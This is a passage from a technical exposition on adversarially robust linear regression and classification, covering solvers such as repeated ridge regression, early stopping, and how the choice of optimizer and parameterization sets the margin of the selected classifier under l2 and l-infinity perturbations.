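For any attack norm, the slope of the loss at the current weights β, with the worst perturbation for β held fixed, is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. The loss under this fixed perturbation is convex, so it never falls below its tangent at β. The worst-case loss is at least as large as this loss at any weights and equal to it at β, so the tangent also touches the worst-case loss at β and bounds it from below.

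The alternating method thus has the same problem with constant steps. Replacing the small step with a complete refit is worse. In the one-point example, suppose the current weight is between 0 and 1. The attacker moves the input to 0.5, and refitting gives β = 2. The prediction is now too high, so the attacker moves the input to 1.5, and refitting gives β = 2/3. The weights then alternate between 2 and 2/3 forever, with worst-case losses of 4 and 0.44, although the minimum is 0.25.

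More elaborate attacks, such as the multi-step ones common for networks, are no remedy, because the perturbations here are already exact.

### Repeated ridge regression

The solver that Ribeiro and colleagues propose in their 2024 paper avoids the kinks by introducing extra variables. It starts from an identity for positive numbers a and b:

**(a + b)² = min over η in (0, 1) of a²/η + b²/(1 − η).**

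To verify it, subtract (a + b)² from the expression being minimized. The difference is

((1 − η)a − ηb)² / (η(1 − η)),

which is never negative and equals zero at η = a/(a + b).

For ℓ2 attacks, set a = |eᵢ| and b = δ‖β‖₂, with a separate ηᵢ for each training point. The training loss becomes the minimum over all the ηᵢ of

(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ²/ηᵢ + ‖β‖₂² × (δ²/n) Σᵢ 1/(1 − ηᵢ).

If the ηᵢ are fixed, this is ridge regression with a weight on each training point. If β is fixed, the identity gives the best ηᵢ directly. The algorithm alternates between the two:

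1. Set every point weight wᵢ and the penalty λ to 1.
2. Solve the ridge problem: minimize (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ‖β‖₂².
3. Compute the errors eᵢ and their mean absolute value m, then update wᵢ = (|eᵢ| + δ‖β‖₂)/|eᵢ| and λ = δ(m + δ‖β‖₂)/‖β‖₂.
4. Return to step 2 until the weights β stop changing.

For ℓ∞ attacks, b is itself a sum of p terms, δ|β₁| + … + δ|β_p|. The identity extends to sums of any length, and each feature then gets its own ridge penalty:

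wᵢ = (|eᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁)/|eᵢ| and λⱼ = δ(m + δ‖β‖₁)/|βⱼ|.

(The published update formulas omit the δ in front of the norm, as substitution into the identity shows.) Points with small errors get large weights, and features with small coefficients get large penalties, which pushes those errors and coefficients further toward zero. This lets a sequence of smooth problems approach both an exact fit and a sparse solution.

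After the first round, neither half of the alternation can raise the loss. The updates divide by |eᵢ| and |βⱼ|, which may go to zero, so to ensure convergence to the minimum, Ribeiro and colleagues replace each term a in the identity by √(a² + ε), with ε = 10⁻²⁰ in their experiments. For any ε > 0, the objective is smooth and jointly convex in β and the extra variables, and the alternation converges to its minimum. As ε goes to zero, that minimum approaches the solution of the original problem.

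The one-point example has an exact formula if ε is ignored. With x = y = 1, the weight after k updates is

β = 1/(1 + δᵏ).

With δ = 0.5, the weights after each round are 0.5, 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, so the error roughly halves each time and the weight doesn't overshoot. With δ = 2, the weight goes to zero, which is the correct solution for a budget above the threshold of 1. Convergence is much slower near the threshold. Reducing the error to one-billionth takes about 2,000 rounds at δ = 0.99, compared with 30 at δ = 0.5.

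### Problem sizes and running times

Each round requires solving a linear system. The direct formula for ridge regression involves a p × p matrix and takes on the order of p²n + p³ operations. When p > n, an equivalent formula is much cheaper:

β = Λ⁻¹Xᵀ(XΛ⁻¹Xᵀ + nW⁻¹)⁻¹y,

where Λ and W are diagonal matrices of the penalties and the point weights. The matrix to invert is only n × n, and the cost is on the order of n²p + n³. For 504 points and 55,067 features, the size of the full wheat dataset after pruning, this is about 10¹⁰ operations instead of 10¹⁴. The formula also copes well with interpolation, because the entries of W⁻¹ simply go to zero as the errors vanish.

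If n and p are both large, even this takes a lot of computation, so Ribeiro and colleagues solve each ridge problem approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of X with vectors. Solving it exactly would waste computation because the next round changes the problem anyway. In one comparison, this version came within 10⁻¹⁰ of the minimum loss in 100 iterations. Gradient descent on the closed-form loss was still about 10⁻⁶ away after 10,000 iterations, each with a similar number of gradient evaluations.

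The usual alternative is CVXPY, a package that rewrites convex problems in a standard form and passes them to a general solver. Ribeiro and colleagues used it for the 2023 experiments on δ̄. The rewritten problem grows with both n and p, so CVXPY can't take advantage of a small n. The table gives running times in seconds on subsets of the wheat features, using CVXPY with its default solver and with the commercial solver MOSEK.

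| Features | CVXPY, default | CVXPY, MOSEK | Repeated ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

From 1,000 features upward, the specialized solver is about 4 to 12 times as fast as the default and 2 to 5 times as fast as MOSEK. On the full dataset, Ribeiro and colleagues report that their solver took less than five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. That gap is far larger than the table suggests, since the default solver needed under three minutes for 30,000 features. The table is the better guide to the typical speedup.

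In the 2025 kernel paper, Ribeiro and colleagues use the same alternation with kernel ridge regression as the inner step. Each round then takes on the order of n³ operations, even with infinitely many derived features.

### Early stopping on clean data

Ordinary gradient descent is sometimes enough if it stops early. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) study gradient descent on the clean squared loss and compare the best point along its path with the most robust linear model. They assume normally distributed inputs and unlimited training data, and measure errors against the noiseless response x·θ.

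Gradient descent started from zero learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In the limit of small steps, after time t it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−vt) of the true weight along a direction with variance v (an eigenvector of the covariance matrix). Ridge regression with penalty 1/t learns a fraction vt/(1 + vt). Gradient descent's fraction is at least as large as ridge's, so its clean error is no higher. Its fraction is also at most 1.2985 times ridge's, so the ℓ2 norm of its weights is at most 30 percent higher.

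Xing, Zhang and Cheng had earlier shown that the most robust linear model under ℓ2 attacks is θ at small budgets, zero at large budgets, and a ridge solution in between. A norm 1.2985 times as large raises the adversarial risk by at most a factor of 1.2985² ≈ 1.686. Scetbon and Dohmatob conclude that, for every ℓ2 budget, some stopping time gives an adversarial risk at most 1.686 times the minimum. When all directions have the same variance, the best stopping time achieves the minimum.

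The factor can be much closer to 1. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01, the true weights are (1, 3), and δ = 0.3. The second feature contributes little to the response, but its large weight accounts for most of the attacker's effect on the prediction.

| Weights | Adversarial risk, ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|
| True weights (gradient descent run to the end) | 0.90 |
| Zero | 1.09 |
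| Gradient descent, best stopping time (t ≈ 2.6) | 0.303 |
| Best linear model | 0.294 |

The guarantee applies to the best stopping time, which depends on the unknown θ. In practice, one would have to choose the stopping time by measuring error on adversarially perturbed held-out data.

With unlimited data, these models are also not overparameterized, and label noise has no effect. With finite data, the comparison with ridge still holds along the directions of the training inputs, so the norm of the weights stays between 1 and 1.3 times that of the ridge solution. Ridge's optimality does not carry over, and Hao and Zhang's second theorem describes data on which no ridge penalty works well.

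Early stopping can still help an overparameterized model on more favorable data. In the earlier example with 1,000 noisy training points, one strong feature and a million faint ones, we can run gradient descent on the mean squared error, scaled so that the strong feature's weight grows at rate 1. At t = 100, it has fully learned the strong feature, but the weights that fit the noise have reached only about a tenth of their final size. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is about 1.4, compared with 10 for the interpolator. Under an ℓ2 attack with budget 0.005, the adversarial risk is about 0.104, compared with 0.128 for the interpolator. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.05 also gave 0.104.

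### When other attack norms defeat early stopping

The variances of the inputs determine what gradient descent learns first, regardless of the attack norm. If all features are uncorrelated and have variance one, every point on the gradient descent path is a scaled-down copy of θ. Shrinking all weights by the same factor is the right response to an ℓ2 attack on such data, but an ℓ∞ attack may require setting some weights to zero and keeping others.

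For example, let θ have one weight of 1 and 10,000 weights of 0.001. The small weights account for only 1 percent of the response's variance but contribute 10 of the total ℓ1 norm of 11. With δ = 0.1 and an ℓ∞ attack, the best scaled-down copy of θ has an adversarial risk of 0.97, while keeping only the large weight gives a risk of 0.036. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the ratio of the first risk to the second can grow without limit as features are added, even as the budget goes to zero.

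Dense weights are much less of a problem for early stopping. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and ‖θ‖₁ is at least c√p‖θ‖₂, so that no small group of weights dominates. Then stopping at the best time comes within a factor of 1.1124 × max(1, 1/c²) of the minimum. When all weights have the same size, c = 1 and early stopping is nearly optimal even under ℓ∞ attacks.

Early stopping can also fail when the attacker can move some features more cheaply than others. Scetbon and Dohmatob consider two uncorrelated features of variance one, true weights (1/√m, 1), and an attack norm

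√(Δx₁²/m + mΔx₂²).

With m = 100 and δ = 1, the attacker can move the first feature by 10 but the second by only 0.1. The first feature explains about 1 percent of the response's variance, so a robust model should ignore it. Doing so gives an adversarial risk of 0.036, compared with 0.91 at the best point on the gradient descent path.

When the attack's norm is the Euclidean length after a linear change of coordinates, as in the example, running gradient descent in the new coordinates turns the attack into an ordinary ℓ2 attack and restores the factor of 1.686. In the example, this means learning the second weight 10,000 times as fast as the first.

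For ℓ∞ attacks, no change of coordinates makes the norm Euclidean. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that if the features are uncorrelated, suitable separate learning rates for each feature bring the adversarial risk within a factor of 1.1124 of the minimum. Their proof doesn't provide a practical way to find those rates. In their experiment, they first found the most robust weights by grid search, then derived the rates from them.

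They therefore propose a different method for general norms. It first estimates θ and the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs, and then minimizes

√((β − θ̂)ᵀΣ̂(β − θ̂)) + δ‖β‖∗.

The square of this expression, with the true θ and Σ, is between 1 and 1.1124 times the adversarial risk. For ℓ∞ attacks and uncorrelated features, the solution shrinks each estimated weight toward zero by an amount inversely proportional to the feature's variance, and sets weights smaller than that amount to zero. This can remove the 10,000 small weights in the example above while keeping the large one.

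The resulting model's adversarial risk is at most 1.1124 times the minimum, plus a term that depends on the squared errors of the estimates of θ and Σ. When p > n, both estimates need additional structure. If only s true weights are nonzero, the squared error for θ can be of order s log(p/s)/n times the noise variance. Estimating Σ accurately requires similar assumptions about the covariance, or many unlabeled inputs.

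## Which separating direction gradient descent selects

In separable classification, many directions drive the worst-case loss to zero, and classifiers with almost the same training loss can differ greatly in robustness. Gradient descent on unperturbed data converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. Under adversarial training, it generally converges to a direction between that one and the one with the largest attack-norm margin, and where it falls between them depends on the attack budget.

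Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ for a training input multiplied by its label, so that the score of point i is zᵢ·w.

### Gradient descent without an attack

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent on separable data makes the weights grow as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts the steps and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ solves the support vector machine problem

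minimize ‖w‖₂ subject to zᵢ·w ≥ 1 for every i.

The direction w(t)/‖w(t)‖₂ therefore tends to ŵ/‖ŵ‖₂. This direction has the largest ℓ2 margin, 1/‖ŵ‖₂, because ŵ has the smallest ℓ2 norm among weights whose lowest score is 1.

The theorem covers the logistic loss and other smooth, decreasing losses with an exponential tail. It requires a small enough step size but holds for any starting point, because the weights diverge and their initial values don't affect the limiting direction. In regression, gradient descent from nonzero weights can end at a different interpolator.

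The exponential tail explains why the margin matters. For the exponential loss, each step adds zᵢ to the weights in proportion to exp(−zᵢ·w). Suppose two points have scores of 100 and 110. The second point then contributes e⁻¹⁰ times as much as the first, or about 0.00005. As the weights grow, nearly all further growth comes from the points with the smallest margin, the support vectors. The limit must then satisfy

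ŵ = Σ αᵢzᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless zᵢ·ŵ = 1.

These are the optimality conditions of the support vector machine. The problem is convex, so any vector that satisfies them along with the constraints is the solution.

Explicit regularization leads to the same direction. Soudry and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosset and colleagues showing that, with an ℓ2 penalty added to the loss, the solution's direction tends to the maximum ℓ2-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. Similarly, the ridge regression solution tends to the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator as its penalty goes to zero.

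With enough features, gradient descent can reach the same direction whether it minimizes the squared loss from zero weights or the logistic loss. With the squared loss, it converges to the minimum ℓ2-norm solution of Xw = y, where the labels are the responses. This solution gives every point a score of 1 and is a combination of the zᵢ, with coefficients αᵢ = yᵢ((XXᵀ)⁻¹y)ᵢ. If no αᵢ is negative, it meets the optimality conditions and equals ŵ. This happens when the inputs are orthogonal, because αᵢ is then 1/‖xᵢ‖₂².

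### Budgets below and above the maximum margin

Recall that the adversarial loss has no minimizer when δ is below γ, the largest attack-norm margin that any classifier achieves on the data.

For δ > γ, Li and colleagues use a short argument to show that a minimizer exists. Every w leaves some point with a score of at most γ‖w‖∗. The attacker lowers that score by δ‖w‖∗, so the average exponential loss is at least

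(1/n) exp((δ − γ)‖w‖∗).

Large weights now raise the loss. Setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of 1, so any minimizer has a dual norm of at most log(n)/(δ − γ).

This minimizer also solves an ordinary training problem with a norm penalty:

minimize (1/n) Σ exp(−zᵢ·w) + λ‖w‖∗.

To find λ, set a subgradient of the adversarial loss to zero and divide by exp(δ‖w‖∗), which is common to all the points. The result is the optimality condition for the penalized problem, with λ equal to δ times the average clean loss at the solution. (The published proof uses the adversarial loss here, which makes λ too large by a factor of exp(δ‖w‖∗).)

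A second threshold lies at or above γ. Zero weights minimize the loss exactly when

δ ≥ ‖(1/n) Σ zᵢ‖,

since the first-order gain from a better fit then never exceeds the damage from the attack. In regression, the weights reach zero at ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁. With labels as responses, the two thresholds are the same number.

For example, suppose there is one feature and the inputs are 1 and 3, both labelled +1. The maximum margin is 1 and the average input is 2. For budgets between 1 and 2, the minimizer is

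w = ½ log((3 − δ)/(δ − 1)).

It goes to infinity as δ falls to 1 and reaches zero at δ = 2. At δ = 1.5 it is about 0.55, and the equivalent penalty is λ ≈ 0.58.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the minimizer is not always unique, although Li and colleagues state that it is for every δ > γ. If the example has two identical copies of its feature, any two nonnegative weights that sum to 0.55 give the same loss.

When δ = γ, every classifier gives at least one point a worst-case score of zero or less, so the average exponential loss can't fall below 1/n.

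### The robust support vector machine

For δ < γ, the counterpart of the ordinary support vector machine is the robust support vector machine:

**minimize ‖w‖₂ subject to yᵢxᵢ·w ≥ 1 + δ‖w‖∗ for every i.**

Each constraint requires a score of at least 1 after the worst perturbation. Geometrically, if we draw a ball of radius δ in the attack norm around every training point, the solution is the boundary that separates the balls with the largest Euclidean margin.

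An equivalent formulation fixes the length of the weights and maximizes the smallest worst-case score:

γ_{2,q}(δ) = max over ‖w‖₂ = 1 of min over i of (zᵢ·w − δ‖w‖∗).

The maximizing vector is the robust max-margin direction u_{2,q}(δ), where q indicates an ℓq attack. It is unique because the robust support vector machine minimizes the strictly convex function ½‖w‖₂² over a convex set. If ŵ now denotes the solution of this problem, then u_{2,q}(δ) = ŵ/‖ŵ‖₂ and γ_{2,q}(δ) = 1/‖ŵ‖₂.

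For ℓ2 attacks, the dual norm is also ℓ2, so the term δ‖w‖∗ equals δ for every w of length 1. Subtracting δ from every candidate's margin doesn't change which margin is largest. As in regression with small budgets, ℓ2 adversarial training therefore selects the same direction as ordinary training for every δ < γ, although the speed of convergence can differ.

### Why gradient descent selects it

The optimality conditions of the robust problem are

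ŵ = Σ αᵢ(zᵢ − δg), with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless zᵢ·ŵ = 1 + δ‖ŵ‖∗,

where g is a subgradient of the dual norm at ŵ. Under an ℓ∞ attack, for instance, g contains the signs of the weights, with any number between −1 and 1 where a weight is zero. The vector zᵢ − δg is the attacked input multiplied by its label, so the conditions are those of an ordinary support vector machine on attacked inputs.

Gradient descent on the exponential loss produces the same structure. Each step adds a positive multiple of

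Σ exp(−(zᵢ·w − δ‖w‖∗)) (zᵢ − δg)

to the weights. From a zero start, the weights are therefore always a nonnegative combination of attacked inputs. As they grow, points with a worst-case score above the minimum contribute exponentially less. The subgradient g depends only on the direction of the weights, so if this direction settles, so do the attacked inputs. The limit is then a combination of the attacked inputs that have the smallest worst-case score. After rescaling to make that score 1, the limit satisfies the optimality conditions above.

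This argument assumes that the direction converges. A second argument, given here for the exponential loss in the limit of very small steps, proves that it does. Let L be the adversarial loss, G its gradient, and u = u_{2,q}(δ).

1. Whatever the current perturbation, every attacked input satisfies (zᵢ − δg)·u ≥ zᵢ·u − δ‖u‖∗ ≥ γ_{2,q}(δ). The negative gradient is a weighted sum of attacked inputs, and the weights add up to L. So ‖G‖₂ ≥ γ_{2,q}(δ)L.
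2. The loss falls at rate ‖G‖₂², so −log L rises at rate ‖G‖₂²/L, which is at least γ_{2,q}(δ)‖G‖₂. The norm of the weights rises at rate ‖G‖₂ at most.
3. At zero weights, L = 1. Hence −log L ≥ γ_{2,q}(δ)‖w‖₂ at all later times.
4. The average loss is at least 1/n times the largest individual loss. Every worst-case score is therefore at least −log(nL), and

(smallest worst-case score)/‖w‖₂ ≥ γ_{2,q}(δ) − log(n)/‖w‖₂.

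The first step also implies that L goes to zero, so the weights diverge and the last term vanishes. The left side can't exceed γ_{2,q}(δ), and only u attains that value, so the direction of the weights must converge to u.

Li and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps. For the ℓ∞ case, they replace the ℓ1 norm with smooth approximations. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) use the ℓ1 norm itself with the logistic loss and obtain the same limit for any constant step size.

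### A mixture of two norms

Li and colleagues also show that the robust problem selects the same direction as

minimize ‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖∗ subject to zᵢ·w ≥ 1 for every i,

for some η that depends on the budget. The first norm comes from gradient descent and the second from the attack. Other optimizers replace the first norm.

The optimality conditions give η explicitly. Take the inner product of the equation for ŵ with ŵ itself. Each point with αᵢ > 0 has a worst-case score of 1, so Σαᵢ = ‖ŵ‖₂². The equation becomes

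ŵ + δ‖ŵ‖₂²g = Σ αᵢzᵢ.

Dividing by ‖ŵ‖₂ turns this into the optimality condition for the mixed norm, with

**η = δ‖ŵ‖₂ = δ/γ_{2,q}(δ).**

At δ = 0, η is zero and the ℓ2 norm alone determines the direction. As δ rises to γ, the worst-case margin γ_{2,q}(δ) shrinks to zero and η grows without limit. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect, in which the bias from the attack outweighs the bias from the algorithm at larger budgets.

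If we scale each classifier so that its lowest score is 1, its ℓ2 margin is 1/‖w‖₂ and its attack-norm margin is 1/‖w‖∗. A larger training budget η gives more weight to the dual norm, so increasing η can never lower the selected classifier's attack-norm margin or raise its ℓ2 margin.

If one direction maximizes both the ℓ2-margin and the ℓ∞-margin, it minimizes every mixture of the two norms, and training converges to it for every attack budget. In their experiment with linear classifiers, Li and colleagues chose four points for which (0, 1) maximizes both margins. The experiment can therefore show how fast training converges, but not how an attack can change the selected direction.

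### Small budgets do not give the maximum attack-norm margin

Training against ℓ∞ attacks can select a direction other than the one with the largest ℓ∞ margin. Li and colleagues show this with two inputs, (10, 1), labelled +1, and (−10, −1), labelled −1. After multiplication by their labels, both points are (10, 1). The maximum ℓ∞-margin direction is (1, 0), and the clean direction is proportional to (10, 1). With δ = 0.5, the attacker reduces both entries by 0.5, and gradient descent tends to the direction of (9.5, 0.5), which differs from both.

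For a single training point, Feng and Paudice derive the general rule under ℓ∞ attacks. The direction has entries proportional to

sign(zⱼ) max(|zⱼ| − δ, 0).

Each feature's absolute value shrinks by δ, and features no larger than δ get no weight. So a budget far below the maximum margin may still leave most of the weight on small features.

Consider one training point with a strong feature of size 1 and 10,000 faint features of size 0.1, labelled +1. The maximum ℓ∞ margin is 1, which a classifier achieves by using the strong feature alone. The formula gives these results:

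| Training budget δ | ℓ∞ margin of the selected direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.05 | 0.102 |
| 0.09 | 0.108 |
| 0.099 | 0.174 |
| 0.1 up to 1 | 1 |

At δ = 0.05, the margin exceeds the budget, so adversarial training achieves its objective, but the classifier is hardly more robust than one trained on clean data. The shared reduction halves each faint weight and barely changes the strong one, yet the faint features still account for more than 99 percent of the ℓ1 norm. The margin improves sharply only when the budget reaches the size of the faint features.

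The theory guarantees that the selected classifier has an attack-norm margin greater than δ. For a general attack norm, it guarantees the maximum margin only in the limit as δ rises to γ. With one training point and an ℓ4 attack, for example, the direction keeps changing as δ increases and reaches the maximum-margin direction only in that limit, unless clean training already selects that direction. The dual of the ℓ4 norm is differentiable away from zero, so no weight stays at zero while its feature is still useful.

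Under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent's direction reaches a maximum-margin direction at some δ below γ. This happens because minimizing the ℓ1 norm subject to zᵢ·w ≥ 1 is a linear program. If we add a small enough multiple of the ℓ2 norm to its objective, the minimizer is still a solution of the original program, the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. The δ at which this happens can be arbitrarily close to γ. For the single point (0.5, 0.49), the maximum margin is 0.5, and the second weight becomes zero only at δ = 0.49.

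At δ = γ, the best possible worst-case score is zero, and only classifiers with the maximum attack-norm margin attain it. Tsilivis and colleagues note that the norm associated with the optimizer no longer matters in this case.

### Two training points under ℓ∞ attacks

Feng and Paudice use an example that can be solved by hand, with two inputs, x₁ = (1/2, 1/4) and x₂ = (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1. The direction (1, 0) achieves the largest ℓ∞ margin, 1/2.

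For nonnegative weights (a, b), the worst-case scores are

- (1/2 − δ)a + (1/4 − δ)b for the first point;
- (1/2 − δ)a + (1/2 − δ)b for the second point.

The first score is never higher than the second, so the first point alone determines the robust margin. Negative weights only lower that margin. The single-point rule for x₁ therefore applies. The selected direction is proportional to (1/2 − δ, 1/4 − δ) when the budget δ is at most 1/4, and it is (1, 0) when 1/4 ≤ δ < 1/2.

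| δ | Direction | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin | Worst-case margin γ_{2,∞}(δ) | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1)/√5 ≈ (0.894, 0.447) | 0.559 | 0.417 | 0.559 | 0 |
| 1/8 | (3, 1)/√10 ≈ (0.949, 0.316) | 0.553 | 0.438 | 0.395 | 0.32 |
| 1/4 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 3/8 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 3 |

Adversarial training with δ = 1/8 makes the classifier robust to perturbations within the training budget, but it raises the ℓ∞ margin only from 0.417 to 0.438, a quarter of the possible improvement to the maximum of 0.5.

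The change at 1/4 follows from the optimality conditions. The first point alone can keep the second weight at zero only if the second entry of x₁ − δg is zero, where g is a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm. This requires g₂ = 1/(4δ), and since g₂ can be at most 1, δ must be at least 1/4. For smaller δ, the second feature of x₁ is still positive after the attack, and gradient descent keeps adding weight to it.

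The path of gradient descent at δ = 1/8 shows the second point gradually losing its influence. The attacked inputs are (3/8, 1/8) and (3/8, 3/8). At zero weights both points have equal influence, so training starts in the direction of their sum, which is proportional to (3, 2). As b grows, the second point's score pulls ahead of the first point's by b/4, and its influence relative to the first shrinks as exp(−b/4). For the exponential loss and very small steps, the path has an exact formula:

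a = 3b − 8 log(4/(1 + 3 exp(−b/4))).

The ratio b/a is about 0.65 at b = 1, 0.48 at b = 10 and 0.35 at b = 100, and it approaches 1/3 as b grows. At b = 100, the training loss is already below 10⁻⁵².

Once δ exceeds 1/2, the data are no longer robustly separable. The average input is (1/2, 3/8), whose largest entry is also 1/2, so no range of budgets in this example gives a finite nonzero solution. The weights diverge along (1, 0) when δ is just below 1/2, and the loss is smallest at zero weights when δ is just above it.

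## How the optimizer and the parameterization change the selected classifier

Gradient descent keeps the ℓ2 norm of the weights small, which under ℓ∞ attacks biases it away from the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ margin. Using a different optimizer, or running gradient descent on a different parameterization of the same linear model, can remove this bias.

### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

Among all steps of a given size, steepest descent takes the one that lowers the loss fastest to first order. The answer depends on the norm that measures the size of a step. If G is the gradient and ‖·‖ the chosen norm, the method moves along

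v = the minimizer of G·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1,

and scales the step by the dual norm of G. Three norms give familiar methods:

- With the ℓ2 norm, v points along −G, which is gradient descent.
- With the ℓ1 norm, the whole step goes to the weight with the largest gradient in absolute value, which is coordinate descent.
- With the ℓ∞ norm, every weight moves by the same amount, in the direction that lowers the loss, which is sign gradient descent.

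Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, for steepest descent on clean separable data with the exponential loss and small enough steps, the margin approaches the largest possible value. The margin here is the score divided by the norm of the weights, using the same norm that defines the algorithm.

In the earlier two-point example, the inputs (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) are both labelled +1. When coordinate descent starts from zero weights, the first feature always has the larger gradient, so the second weight stays at zero. Sign gradient descent from the same starting point increases both weights equally at every step.

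| Clean training with | Direction | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 0.417 | 0.559 | 0.625 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.530 | 0.750 |

Coordinate descent finds the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ margin, gradient descent the one with the largest ℓ2 margin, and sign gradient descent the one with the largest ℓ1 margin. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that this holds in general, because each method keeps the weights small in the dual of one attack norm. Clean training with the right optimizer therefore gives the linear classifier that is most robust on the training set.

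Experiments tested this prediction on synthetic separable data with more features (p) than points (n), using three random seeds. For each attack norm, they measured the largest perturbation each classifier could tolerate without training errors. The classifier from the predicted optimizer tolerated the largest perturbation every time, and its advantage grew with p/n. An explicit penalty on the dual norm did equally well once its coefficient was small enough. Neither method guarantees anything about new data, since the margin only describes the neighborhood of the training points.

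### Adding the attack

Tsilivis and colleagues extend the result to adversarial training. They consider steepest descent in an ℓr norm on the worst-case exponential loss, in the limit of infinitely small steps. For any ℓp attack with a budget δ below the maximum margin γ, and from any starting point, their theorem states that

**minimum over i of (zᵢ·w − δ‖w‖∗)/‖w‖_r tends to its largest possible value, γ_r(δ).**

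Equivalently, training approaches a solution of

minimize ‖w‖_r subject to zᵢ·w ≥ 1 + δ‖w‖∗ for every i.

The limit is thus the minimum-ℓr-norm classifier that fits every perturbed training point. For r = 2, this is the robust max-margin direction u_{2,q}(δ).

The proof follows the one for gradient descent, with the weights measured in the ℓr norm and the gradient in its dual. The theorem describes only the margin, so if several directions share the largest margin, which can happen for r = 1, it does not determine which of them training approaches. It also assumes infinitely small steps, which avoids the difficulties that kinks in the dual norm cause for algorithms with finite steps. Feng and Paudice have since removed this assumption for gradient descent under ℓ∞ attacks.

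As with gradient descent, the limit minimizes a weighted sum of two norms, ‖w‖_r + η‖w‖∗, among classifiers with zᵢ·w ≥ 1 for every i, but here η = δ/γ_r(δ).

In the two-point example, an ℓ∞ attack with δ = 1/8 changes gradient descent's selected direction from (2, 1) to (3, 1). Sign gradient descent still selects (1, 1) for every budget below 1/4, even though (1, 1) has the lowest ℓ∞ margin of the three directions in the table. Coordinate descent still selects (1, 0).

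### Matched norms

Coordinate descent has no reason to move, because its norm is the dual of the attack norm. When ‖·‖_r and ‖·‖∗ are the same norm,

(zᵢ·w − δ‖w‖∗)/‖w‖∗ = zᵢ·w/‖w‖∗ − δ.

An attack with budget δ reduces every classifier's attack-norm margin by δ, so the classifier with the largest margin before the attack also has the largest margin after it, for every δ from zero up to γ.

Coordinate descent can reach a much larger ℓ∞ margin than gradient descent. In the earlier example of one training point with a strong feature of size 1 and 10,000 faint features of size 0.1, gradient descent's margin stays near 0.1 even with δ = 0.05. Coordinate descent puts all the weight on the strong feature and reaches the maximum margin of 1, with or without the attack.

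With a matched optimizer, adversarial training finds the most robust classifier at any budget below γ, including zero, but a mismatched optimizer may need a budget close to γ. Faghri and colleagues' objection that the analyst must know the largest feasible budget therefore applies only to mismatched optimizers.

However, coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, which is slow for large models. Tsilivis and colleagues also found it hard to run with large budgets, and the kinks of the ℓ1 norm are a likely reason. In the example above with δ = 0.95, the attack reduces the strong feature to 0.05. If the code sets the sign of a zero weight to 0, an unused faint feature still appears at its full size of 0.1, so coordinate descent updates its weight instead. Once that weight is positive, the attacked feature equals 0.1 − 0.95 = −0.85, and the next step pushes the weight back past zero.

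### Comparison with regression

In regression, the solution is also the same for every budget up to δ̄, but the attack alone determines the norm, so any algorithm that minimizes the loss finds this solution. In classification with a budget below γ, the norm depends on the optimizer, so the optimizer must be chosen to give the right one.

Regression and classification differ under an ℓ4 attack, whose dual norm is ℓ4/3. In regression, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm on clean data can miss the interpolator with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm, but adversarial training with even a tiny ℓ4 budget makes that interpolator optimal. In classification, the same descent method on clean data already finds the largest ℓ4 margin, and a small attack budget does not increase it.

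We can also compare the two ranges on the same data by treating the labels as regression responses. If β̂ is the minimum dual-norm interpolator, the earlier bound on its norm becomes ‖β̂‖∗ ≤ 1/δ̄, because every response has absolute value 1. As a classifier, β̂ has margin 1/‖β̂‖∗. Therefore

δ̄ ≤ 1/‖β̂‖∗ ≤ γ,

and the range in classification is at least as wide as the one in regression.

### Diagonal linear networks

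The optimizer's effect depends on which parameters it updates. A diagonal linear network writes each weight as a difference of two squares,

wⱼ = u₊ⱼ² − u₋ⱼ²,

and runs gradient descent on the u's. Any weight vector w has this form, so the network represents exactly the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model.

The training path is very different. The gradient for u₊ⱼ contains a factor of u₊ⱼ, so parameters that are already large grow faster. For a single clean training point z with the exponential loss and very small steps, both models have exact solutions. Let s be the loss accumulated over training time. Starting from zero, the ordinary model has wⱼ = zⱼs. If every u starts at α/√(2p), the diagonal network has

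wⱼ = (α²/p) sinh(4zⱼs).

An ordinary weight grows in proportion to its feature, whereas a diagonal network's weight eventually grows exponentially, at a rate set by its feature. In the example with one strong feature and 10,000 faint ones, stopping at a training loss of 0.001 gives these margins:

| Model | Starting scale α | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear model | – | 0.101 |
| Diagonal network | 10 | 0.118 |
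| Diagonal network | 1 | 0.84 |
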